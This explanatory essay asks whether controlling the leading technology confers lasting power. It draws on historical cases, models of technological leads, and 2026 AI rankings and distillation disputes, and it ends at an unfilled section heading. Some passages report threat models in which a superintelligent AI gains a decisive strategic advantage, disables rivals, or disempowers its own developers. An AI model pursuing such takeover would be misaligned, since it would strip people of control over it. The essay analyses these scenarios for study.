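# Does control of the most capable technology give power over the future?

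## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The claim is that whoever develops and deploys the best technology of the day comes to decide, because of it, how the long-run future goes. Versions of this claim appear in histories of European conquest and of Britain's industrial rise. The most discussed version today is about artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the chapter *the free world must prevail* of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all thinking, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

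The frontier is the most capable technology that exists at a given time. A technological lead is how far one actor is ahead of its rivals, measured either in ideas that only the leader has or in the time rivals would need to catch up. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to other users, firms and countries. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and raises productivity in many industries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. AGI would be an unusual general-purpose technology because it could do the research that produces better AI.

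### What "power" might mean

"Power over the future" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Power over people is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, by paying them, threatening them or controlling something they need. Power over outcomes is weaker, requiring only that the actor's choices affect which future happens, even if no one intended the effect. Power to get what one wants is the most demanding, because the actor's actions must cause the future to go the way the actor wanted.

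Suppose a company has the best AI in the world, and banks, hospitals and ministries in fifty countries run on it. The company can raise their prices or cut them off, so it has a great deal of power over people. Its chief executive would like the whole industry to pause for a year to check that the next generation of systems is safe. But a rival is four months behind and does not plan to stop, and customers will move to whoever is ahead, so she releases the new system on schedule. Her decision may shape events for decades, which is power over outcomes. But she did not get the industry-wide pause she wanted, and she could not have got it by pausing alone, because the rival would have gone ahead.

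In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want American AI companies to slow down should ask what the gap with China would look like after a slowdown. They divide Chinese AI capability into a home-grown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and training on American models' outputs. If the American part is large, a slowdown by American companies would also slow China, and the companies would be freer to choose their pace than the gap in months suggests.

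### The steps the claim needs

On the strongest reading, where the owner of the best technology gets the long-run future it wants, six things have to hold.

1. Others must adopt the technology or fall behind. If countries and firms can decline it at little cost, the owner has a product to sell and no hold over anyone. (How far technology forces societies along in this way is an old dispute, under the name of technological determinism.)
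2. The lead must last long enough for the leader to use it, and leads in strategically important technologies have typically run from a few months to a few years.
3. The lead must turn into wealth or force. A country can be first with an invention and see others earn most of the money from it.
4. Someone must control the leading group. A country or a company is a great many people, and "the United States leads" leaves open which Americans, if any, are deciding.
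5. Competition must leave that person free to choose. Groups that gain resources faster tend to make up a growing share of the world, whatever anyone intends. This tendency is called selection pressure, and under enough of it a leader who spends resources on anything except staying ahead soon stops being the leader.
6. The result must endure. Power over the next decade becomes power over the long-run future only with some lock-in, a state in which a feature of the world, such as who rules or by which values, is very hard to reverse.

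Nobody can test the whole claim at once, because there is only one history and most of the future the claim describes has not happened yet. Its individual steps are easier to check. A country that refused an important technology and stayed rich and independent would count against the first step, and an inventor whose rivals caught up within weeks would count against the second. Evidence on the fifth and sixth steps has to come more from models, because few cases have run for long enough.

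The probabilities of the steps also multiply. As an illustration, someone who gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90% each, the figure is about 53%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

This arithmetic understates the case for the claim in two ways. First, a step that fails often still has lasting effects. A lead that disappears after three years may already have determined where a border runs or who wrote a constitution. Second, wealth and force are alternative routes, so the third step fails only if both fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time.

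Wealth and force are connected, though. In the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A company that seeks power through wealth therefore needs either some force of its own or the protection of a state that has it, and the state may want something in return. A government with a large military lead has less to fear from confiscation and can take wealth it did not create.

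### From front-runner to singleton

Grace's group was reading *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its fifth chapter contains the best-known argument that one AI project could end up in charge of everything. Bostrom says such a project would need a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace describes as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the level required changes over time, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. The entry adds that domination may take much more than the ability to destroy. A ruler may also have to be safe from attack, which would rule out a state that could wipe out its enemies but would be destroyed in the attempt.

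A singleton might come afterwards. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its territory, including taxation. The concept is much broader than dictatorship. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code could count, if everyone accepted it and punished violations. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

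A singleton has power over outcomes by definition, but it need not give any one person much power over people. It could also form without a front-runner, if the world drifted into a shared moral code. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore one of several ways a singleton could form.

Bostrom argues that a project's chance of getting the advantage depends on the speed of the takeoff, his term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it side by side. At speeds in between, a constant lead in time can temporarily produce an enormous gap in capability. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. For the first nine months, the leader's progress depends mostly on outside effort. It then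 reaches a crossover, after which its AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and it achieves strong superintelligence three months later, at month twelve. The follower, which started at month six, does not reach its own crossover until month fifteen.

The example depends on the shape of the curve. On the same numbers, the follower reaches strong superintelligence at month eighteen, so the leader has six months to do something irreversible, and less if the follower copies any of its work. Bostrom thinks the leader might well use that time to disable its competitors. He also says an AI project could be harder to copy than a human one, because a follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's ideas, and an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire. Grace objects that if most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of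 the world, then the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the leader.

Later writers have relied more on the automation of research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a small initial lead that grows rapidly once one group has automated AI research and development. That group then interferes with its adversaries' AI projects and builds an economic, an industrial and finally a military advantage. In this version the leader uses wealth first and then force, whereas Bostrom's leader might disable its rivals immediately. The paper also notes that a country could win the race and still not get what it wants. If the United States built a superintelligence and failed to align or control it, the system could disempower both the United States and China.

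### What could stop the front-runner

The most common objection is that technologies spread. Christiano argues in a section of Grace's post that a small group with a better technology will usually still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, because the rest of the world is so much larger. Such a group will normally sell or lease its technology, since a technology is worth more the more widely people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He noted in the comments that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (about $10 trillion). Another commenter thought this standard too strict, because a project would not need half the world economy if it could defeat the world's main armies. Christiano did accept that a very fast change in capability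 could produce a decisive strategic advantage, above all if it took most of the world by surprise, so the disagreement is largely about how likely such a jump is.

Rivals can also combine. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, paraphrases and then argues against a view he had often heard, that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful and coalitions will form to balance whoever is in front. Widespread use of a technology also does not make its maker a ruler. Grace imagines an AI more capable than all of humanity whose copies work for thousands of different owners. In a sense that AI has taken over the world, but the same people as before, or at least as many, make the decisions.

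A project that clears all this and holds a decisive strategic advantage may still not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine adaptation of Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways it might have turned that monopoly into a singleton. One was to threaten or launch a first strike on the Soviet Union, which Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann each supported at times. A gentler way was the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put an international agency in charge of nuclear technology and had the permanent members of the UN Security Council give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. The United States proposed the plan, but Stalin, who could see that his side would be outvoted, rejected it.

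Bostrom lists several things that hold human groups back in such a position. Most people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states are similar. They also refuse to do some things, whatever they might gain. Conspirators have reason to fear each other too: if sixty members of a group of a hundred can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so everyone has a reason to keep the existing rules. Acting on their advantage would also do harm, which in the 1940s would have meant the mass killing of civilians. Bostrom expects these constraints to be much weaker for a superintelligent AI that acts as a single agent. Even for a human group, the harm would be smaller if the group were so superior that it could disarm every rival without killing anyone.

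The Americans may not have had the option at all. One reader replying to Grace pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that destroying a few more cities might only have sent Stalin's army across the rest of Europe. If they didn't have the option, the episode is weak evidence about restraint, but better evidence that being the only country with the most powerful weapon doesn't always give a decisive strategic advantage.

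### Who leads in AI in late 2026

American companies currently lead in AI, and their order depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, compiles an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. In November 2026, its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked that Anthropic model first of 74, with 65 points. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third, the latter with 61 points.

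Which model comes first depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra beats Fable on robotics and on building 3D scenes. Astra also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). On Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Fable seventh in the week to 22 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

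The top-ranked model also changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index on 27 October, but three weeks later it ranked behind four other models, including another from Anthropic. None of this looks like a decisive strategic advantage for any one company.

The gap between countries is larger than the gap between companies. According to an estimate in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. If anyone in AI has a lead that could last, it is probably the country with the most chips rather than the company that currently has the best model.

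## How military and economic competition forces the adoption of technology

The claim's first step is that other people must adopt a new technology or fall behind. The extreme version is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and forces societies to change with it. Jacques Ellul, a French theorist of technology, held that people choose their technologies, but under so much pressure that they end up choosing the efficient method anyway. Few scholars now defend technological determinism, and most use "determinist" as a criticism.

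Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, has defended a theory in which the pressure to adopt technology comes from other people. He published it in 2015 under the name military-economic adaptationism and explained it at length in 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. By then he led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

### How the pressure works

At first, anyone can ignore a new technology. Then one group uses it and becomes richer or better armed, so it can undersell its neighbours, buy up what they need or attack them. Some neighbours adopt the technology too. The others lose land, trade or people to those who did, and eventually nearly everyone left uses it. This can happen even if nobody wants it. In response to an old slogan that technology forces no one and "merely opens the door", Dafoe agreed that it opens the door but added that military and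 economic competition "forces us through".

Dafoe describes this selection as having layers. At the lowest layer, what people build depends on their own ideas and those of the people around them. Someone can invent a new kind of art without anyone's permission, but to spread it everywhere she needs money and needs powerful groups not to object too much. The culture limits her first, and then the economy. Whole societies face the same limits, plus military competition, which may be absent for a century and then come from a neighbouring society. Dafoe put the natural environment above all of these, because a society can beat every neighbour and still ruin the land it lives on. The higher layers seldom act, which leaves a lot of freedom below them for a time.

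Most of the pressure comes without any fighting, because people see what happened to others and adopt early. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another to see which crash, and a general staff that studies a foreign war is doing something similar. Governments surely do behave this way, but counting this as competition makes the theory harder to test. If fear of a future war counts as military competition, almost any peacetime adoption can count as evidence for the theory, unless someone checks whether the people involved were actually afraid.

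Dafoe gives the example of Britain, which began with small local power stations. The historian Thomas Hughes thought these suited British ideas of democracy. Dafoe says this arrangement lasted until the Second World War, when its costs became excessive. But in 1926, in peacetime, Parliament had already set up a board to build a national grid, so while cost was certainly a pressure, it is less clear that military competition was.

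### The constructivist objection

Later historians and sociologists, known as social constructivists, looked for the force that writers like Ellul had described and didn't find it. They closely studied how particular technologies developed and found people with rival visions, many of which failed. The bicycle, for example, could have ended up with a different design.

Some constructivists also think that belief in determinism does harm. In science and technology studies, Dotson (2015) argues that people learn from their social circumstances to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and that this belief weakens democratic control. Dotson applies the same criticism to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation". Dafoe replies to this kind of criticism that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will meet equal resistance, so that they can direct them elsewhere.

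He also thinks both sides are right about what they studied. Scholars who study decisions up close tend to conclude that ideas and individuals matter, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no individual seems to alter. War, for example, is almost absent from a study of one workshop, even though it appears throughout a history of a thousand years. In the 80,000 Hours interview he compares the disagreement to an imaginary science of waves, in which one school studies the wind, another throws rocks into the water, and an eccentric points out that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The two schools would be wrong to dismiss the eccentric just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon raises the water.

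A close study of one workshop could hardly show competition forcing a technology on anyone, so the lack of such observations doesn't prove that it never happens. But competition selects for performance, and several designs may perform equally well, so even fierce competition may leave much about a technology open, such as who can repair it and who has to live next to it. Comparing competition to the Moon's pull on the sea also fails in one respect, because military competition consists of decisions by people, who can sometimes agree to stop.

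Dafoe concedes that, since people mostly act on threats they imagine, a critic can say that an ideology of military greatness drives them and that competition has little effect. One way to test this is to look at what happened to a society whose leaders didn't take the threat seriously.

### Japan before and after Perry

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. By his account, the shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. Samurai stayed at the top of society, and the country kept to itself for over two hundred years.

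The claim that Japan gave up guns is too strong. The shogunate controlled gunsmiths and restricted ownership, but historians have found guns throughout the period. Lords kept them in their armouries, and farmers used them to drive boar and deer away from their crops. But the guns mostly stopped improving. Japanese gunsmiths were still making matchlocks, a sixteenth-century design, after European armies had moved on to flintlocks and then to percussion caps.

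Tokugawa Japan also had little reason to improve its weapons. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) points out that threats from abroad were mild until the 1850s, which made seclusion easy to enforce. Japan in this period is therefore a better example of what happens to military technology without competition than of a society that gave up a useful weapon while its rivals kept theirs.

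In the previous century, Japan's lords fought each other constantly and took up guns within decades of first seeing them. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, uses this episode to test whether guns caused the large infantry armies and strong states of the time. In Europe guns and strong governments developed together over centuries, so it is hard to tell which caused which. In Japan guns arrived already developed, in 1543. Morillo finds that the changes had begun before then, which points to government as the cause, since changes caused by guns should have come well after that date.

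Morillo argues that foot soldiers can withstand cavalry only if each man trusts his neighbour not to run away. That trust usually comes from drill, which requires a ruler who can gather men and feed them while they train. Competition among the lords had already favoured the better-organised domains, whose armies could make good use of guns. If he is right, a rival who buys the weapon without copying the organisation behind it hasn't caught up.

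In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought steamships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open to trade. By Dafoe's account, Perry demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. The shogunate gave way, and in the treaties that followed Japan lost the right to set its own import tariffs. Western ships then bombarded two of the strongest domains, Satsuma in 1863 and Chōshū in 1864. The two domains led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. They had fought the civil war on an anti-Western platform but dropped it once they were in power.

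*Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes how Japan then reformed its government and military. The lords surrendered their domains to the emperor in 1869, and the government began turning them into prefectures in 1871. Conscripts replaced the samurai in 1873. The new army followed the French model and the navy the British one, and a national land tax helped pay for the reforms. In 1887 the statesman Inoue Kaoru said that Japan had to become a "European-style empire on the edge of Asia". Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

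This sequence fits Dafoe's mechanism very closely. Japan kept its way of life until a foreign power strong enough to end it arrived. The sea probably delayed this, since a country on the open steppe would not have kept its way of life for two centuries.

### Why China reformed later

China met the same pressure a decade earlier and did much less about it. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and Britain and France defeated it again in 1860. From the 1860s China built arsenals, shipyards and a few factories but left most of its institutions alone. In 1877 the authorities tore up its first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometres long, amid local unrest. Annual tax revenue was 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and barely higher in 1890. A coup ended an attempt at wider reform in 1898 within months, and a serious programme began only in 1901.

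Haym and Motin attribute the difference to each country's past rank. China had dominated Asia for centuries, so its leaders and the officials under them had good reason to think the old ways worked. Haym and Motin call this "embeddedness". Many Chinese leaders of the 1860s believed that China could beat the Europeans if it tried. Japan had long been weak, and its leaders knew it. On this theory, reform needs leaders who accept that there is a problem and an elite willing to carry out the solution, and long success makes both less likely.

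Koyama and colleagues explain the same contrast by size. Their model treats a country as a line that enemies attack from one end or both. The damage they do shrinks with distance from the border. The state's strength also fades with distance from its base. The state pays a fixed cost for having a base, plus an amount proportional to the square of its strength. If it leaves too long a stretch unprotected, a revolution follows.

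With a single enemy, the state puts its base near that border, and the length of the country makes no difference to the strength it needs. With an enemy at each end, one central government has to reach both borders from somewhere near the middle, and it needs a strength of

$$M = \frac{\Lambda_l + \Lambda_r}{2} + \frac{\beta\chi}{2} - (\alpha + \beta)\delta$$

Here $\Lambda_l$ and $\Lambda_r$ are the two threats, $\chi$ is the length of the country, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which threats and state strength fade with distance, and $\delta$ is the longest stretch the state can leave unprotected.

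For example, if both threats and both rates are 1 and $\delta$ is 0.1, a country of length 1 needs a strength of 1.3, which costs 1.69 units. A country of length 10 needs a strength of 5.8, which costs 33.6 units, about twenty times as much, but it has only ten times the tax revenue. If either country were split between two governments, each based near its own border, each government would need a strength of 0.9, for a total cost of 1.62 units. Splitting would therefore save the large country nearly all of its spending on strength, but it would save the small country almost nothing while doubling its fixed cost.

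China was a large country threatened from two sides, by Russia on its land frontier and by Western navies on its coast. In 1874 its senior officials argued openly about which threat to defend against. Giving the provinces their own armies and revenues had helped to defeat the Taiping Rebellion, a vast uprising in the south, but the court feared that strong provinces would break away. This fear proved justified when the provincial assemblies it set up after 1900, as part of its reforms, helped to bring down the dynasty in 1911–12. In Japan, by contrast, pooling resources under one government served both defence and reform.

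The two explanations disagree about geography. Haym and Motin say that if geography were decisive, China, which bordered British, French and Russian territory, should have reformed before Japan, an island. In the model of Koyama and colleagues, having several fronts made reform hard. Their model also fits the resistance in Japan better, which Haym and Motin's theory leads them to play down. Peasants revolted in 1873 and 1874 against the land tax, conscription and public schools, and in some places people believed that the government was sending human blood down the telegraph lines to foreigners. Samurai rebelled in 1877. The government crushed these revolts.

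Both theories explain a pair of outcomes that were already known, which is easier than predicting them. But Koyama and colleagues also apply theirs to Korea and Vietnam, which were too small to save themselves by reform, and to the Russian and Ottoman empires, which were large and fell apart.

China supports Dafoe's argument better than Japan does in one way. Many of China's leaders did not believe in the threat, but they still lost Hong Kong, 600,000 square kilometres in the north, and Taiwan, and the dynasty finally fell. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pressure exists only in the minds of people who admire military power. But the dynasty lasted seventy years after its first defeat, and China itself survived. "Adopt or lose ground" is a reasonable description if it isn't taken to predict when the losses will come.

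### Evidence from two centuries of adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad test the hypothesis that states adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them. Their data cover twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. New technology nearly always hurts someone at home, and those people lobby against it. A government tends to give in to them unless it is more worried about a foreign challenge. The strength gained from new technology also matters most against a rival of similar power, because a much weaker state backs down anyway.

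They measure how unevenly power is spread with an index called systemic concentration:

$$\text{SYSCON} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, and $\pi_i$ is state $i$'s average share of the world's total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

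Milner and Solstad's main regression predicts that when the concentration index falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, use of a new technology per person will grow by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. This effect is bigger than those they find for civil war, war between states or a comparable change in how democratic a country is. It becomes about a fifth larger when they leave out televisions and cash machines, which are not much use against an invader. This is probably the paper's best evidence that security is part of the explanation. They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another, and found that changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

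The evidence that concentration causes the change is weaker than it appears from the sample of over 80,000 observations. The index has one value per year for the whole world, so there are only 188 data points, and those for neighbouring years are similar. The standard errors in the main regression allow for similarity within one country's use of one technology, which does not solve this problem. Milner and Solstad find the same relationship when they use only the yearly averages, but something else that changes over decades, such as openness to trade, could have caused both trends. Steel and energy use are also partly measures of technology, although the result holds without them.

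They look closely at Sweden's decision to fund railways. Its parliament had refused to pay for them for more than 25 years, and some opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the state committed to a large railway programme. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later arranged the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue. The fear of attack is on record even though nobody was attacking Sweden, which is good support for Dafoe's point about anticipated threats.

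It is weaker support for the concentration index, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war seems to have mattered more than the gradual shift in the balance of power.

If their hypothesis is right, the pressure on other countries to adopt a technology is weakest when one or two powers are far ahead of the rest. A few dominant powers may also find it easier to keep a technology to themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for a while by cooperating to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries could therefore adopt a technology more slowly when the lead is very large than when it is small.

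### Military technology before the railways

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, go back much further. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 pre-industrial societies used, across 35 regions and almost 10,000 years. One theory they test says that technology grows in proportion both to the number of people in the world, $N$, and to the technology that already exists, $T$:

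$$\frac{dT}{dt} = kNT$$

More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives each of them more to build on. Consistent with this, world population strongly predicted advances in military technology, as did a region's closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, iron-working and horse-riding. An individual state's population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role.

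This seems to contradict Morillo and both explanations of China's delay, all of which give the state a large role. Some of the disagreement is about timescale. Turchin and colleagues sampled each region once a century, so their data would hardly show a lag like the one between Japan's reforms of the 1870s and China's after 1901. Morillo, meanwhile, asks what makes a weapon effective once a society has it.

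Turchin and colleagues also describe a process very like Dafoe's, in which fear of mounted archers from the steppe led farming societies to adopt better armour, better fortifications and cavalry of their own. But they measure connection by distance from a trade route, which can't show whether a weapon spread because people feared it, admired it or were selling it. Their results do suggest that being well connected mattered more than being a large or well-run state, which would be surprising if military technology mainly belonged to whoever was already powerful.

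### What the first adopter gets

Military and economic competition creates pressure to adopt new technology, at least when the technology affects war or wealth, and over decades rather than years. This doesn't necessarily give the first adopter control over its rivals, because they can escape that control by adopting the technology too. Once they catch up, the competition continues, so the first adopter also remains under pressure.

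The Western powers did gain a hold over Japan. They dictated its tariffs for half a century, and Japan regained full control of them only in 1911. But they also helped Japan end that hold. French instructors were drilling the shogun's troops by 1866, and Japan modeled its navy on Britain's. In the terms used earlier, the United States had some power over people in Japan, and Perry's visit had an enormous effect on outcomes. But Perry had come for trade, and less than ninety years later Japan was fighting the United States for control of the Pacific.

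## How long a technological lead lasts when ideas leak and progress speeds up

Japan defeated Russia about fifty years after Perry's visit. A follower that needs fifty years to catch up leaves the leader plenty of time to act. In AI the followers are only months behind, so whether a lead gives power over the future depends largely on how much a leader could do in a few months.

### From thirty years to three

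In a 2019 AI Impacts post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a technological lead of a few months might be enough to conquer the world. He relied on Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo guessed that a country in the industrial era would have needed a thirty-year lead to conquer everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. He thought that if all of Germany in 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world. No country actually got thirty years ahead, because several industrialised at about the same time.

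If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress takes between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research, because they would still depend on people in ordinary companies and governments. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, if it chose to, at 30% or more.

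Thirty years is a guess, and probably too low. Germany in 1939 imported most of its oil and iron ore, and its army would have had to occupy several continents. But Kokotajlo himself found a mistake in the other half of the argument.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo noticed that he had been treating a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. He explains this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

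Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that nobody else has. A follower that gains 10 ideas a year is three years behind. If research speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of only 0.3 years. To be three years ahead at the new speed, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show when this happens. In the model, projects discover ideas and decide whether to share or hoard each one. Every project can use a shared idea immediately, but other projects have to rediscover a hoarded one. A project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

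If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the follower makes the same progress as the leader, a fixed time later. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower gets those ideas too, as if a strong wind behind both cars supplied most of their acceleration. The lead in ideas then grows slightly, while the lead in time shrinks a great deal.

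A little algebra shows how much. Let $A$ be the number of ideas the leader can use, growing at a rate $g$, and let $h$ be the share of its new ideas that it discovers in-house. Let $D$ be its lead in ideas. Both projects receive the public ideas, so these cancel out, and the lead grows only through the difference in what each discovers for itself:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = hgD$$

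By the time research is $R$ times faster, the lead in ideas is $R^h$ times what it was. The lead in time is roughly the lead in ideas divided by the pace of research, so it is $R^{h-1}$ times what it was. A leader that starts 30 ideas ahead would fare as follows:

| | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with 10 new ideas a year | 30 | 3 years |
| At 100 new ideas a year, all ideas hoarded | 300 | 3 years |
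| At 100 new ideas a year, 90% of ideas public | about 38 | about 0.4 years |

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible. He wrote that if the leader produces only a small part of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through the speed-up is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

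A reader then asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that it would be good evidence for this if the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year. His original claim already implies something like this, since thirty years at 10 ideas a year and three years at 100 a year both give a lead of 300 ideas. If 300 ideas is the threshold, a leader may be getting closer to it even while its lead in years shrinks.

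But it may be getting closer very slowly. If 90% of ideas were public, research would have to become ten billion times faster before a lead of 30 ideas grew to 300. If the leader hoarded everything, a tenfold speed-up would be enough. Whether we measure the lead in ideas or years therefore matters less than $h$, the share of progress that the leader both makes and keeps secret.

In the model, all ideas are equally valuable, and each leaks either immediately or never. Real ideas usually leak after a delay. If every idea leaks after four months, a follower that can use it immediately stays four months behind, however fast research moves. The leader is then ahead by about 3 ideas if it produces 10 a year, and by about 33 if it produces 100. So if Kokotajlo is right that leaks will speed up less than research, followers could stay the same number of months behind while those months matter more.

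### How ideas get out

The easiest way to learn a rival's idea is to read about it, but sometimes just knowing that something is possible is almost enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies likewise built their own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less computing power.

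Ideas also leak when people move. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater memorised the design of its spinning machines and left for the United States in 1789. In AI, people move both to and from the leaders, who can usually pay more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The leaders can also read whatever their followers publish. So it's far from obvious that the movement of staff and papers helps followers more than leaders.

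Espionage can give a follower a great deal of knowledge at once, but the follower may still lack materials and facilities. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Even with stolen documents, it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium.

AI companies also face a newer kind of leak, called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to know how the strong model works. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 73% on a hard mathematics test, compared with R1's 80%, but a much smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters,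 scored only 29%.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts also told Osmonbekov that it was not the only explanation (*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, 2026).

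The evidence better fits the view that distillation is one factor among several. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not all of it, partly because a developer still has to train its model by trial and error to get strong reasoning. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, a very strong model that Moonshot released in July 2026. However, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if customers seldom see American models' most dangerous skills, since distillation can copy only what appears in a model's answers.

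### Selling a technology or hiding it

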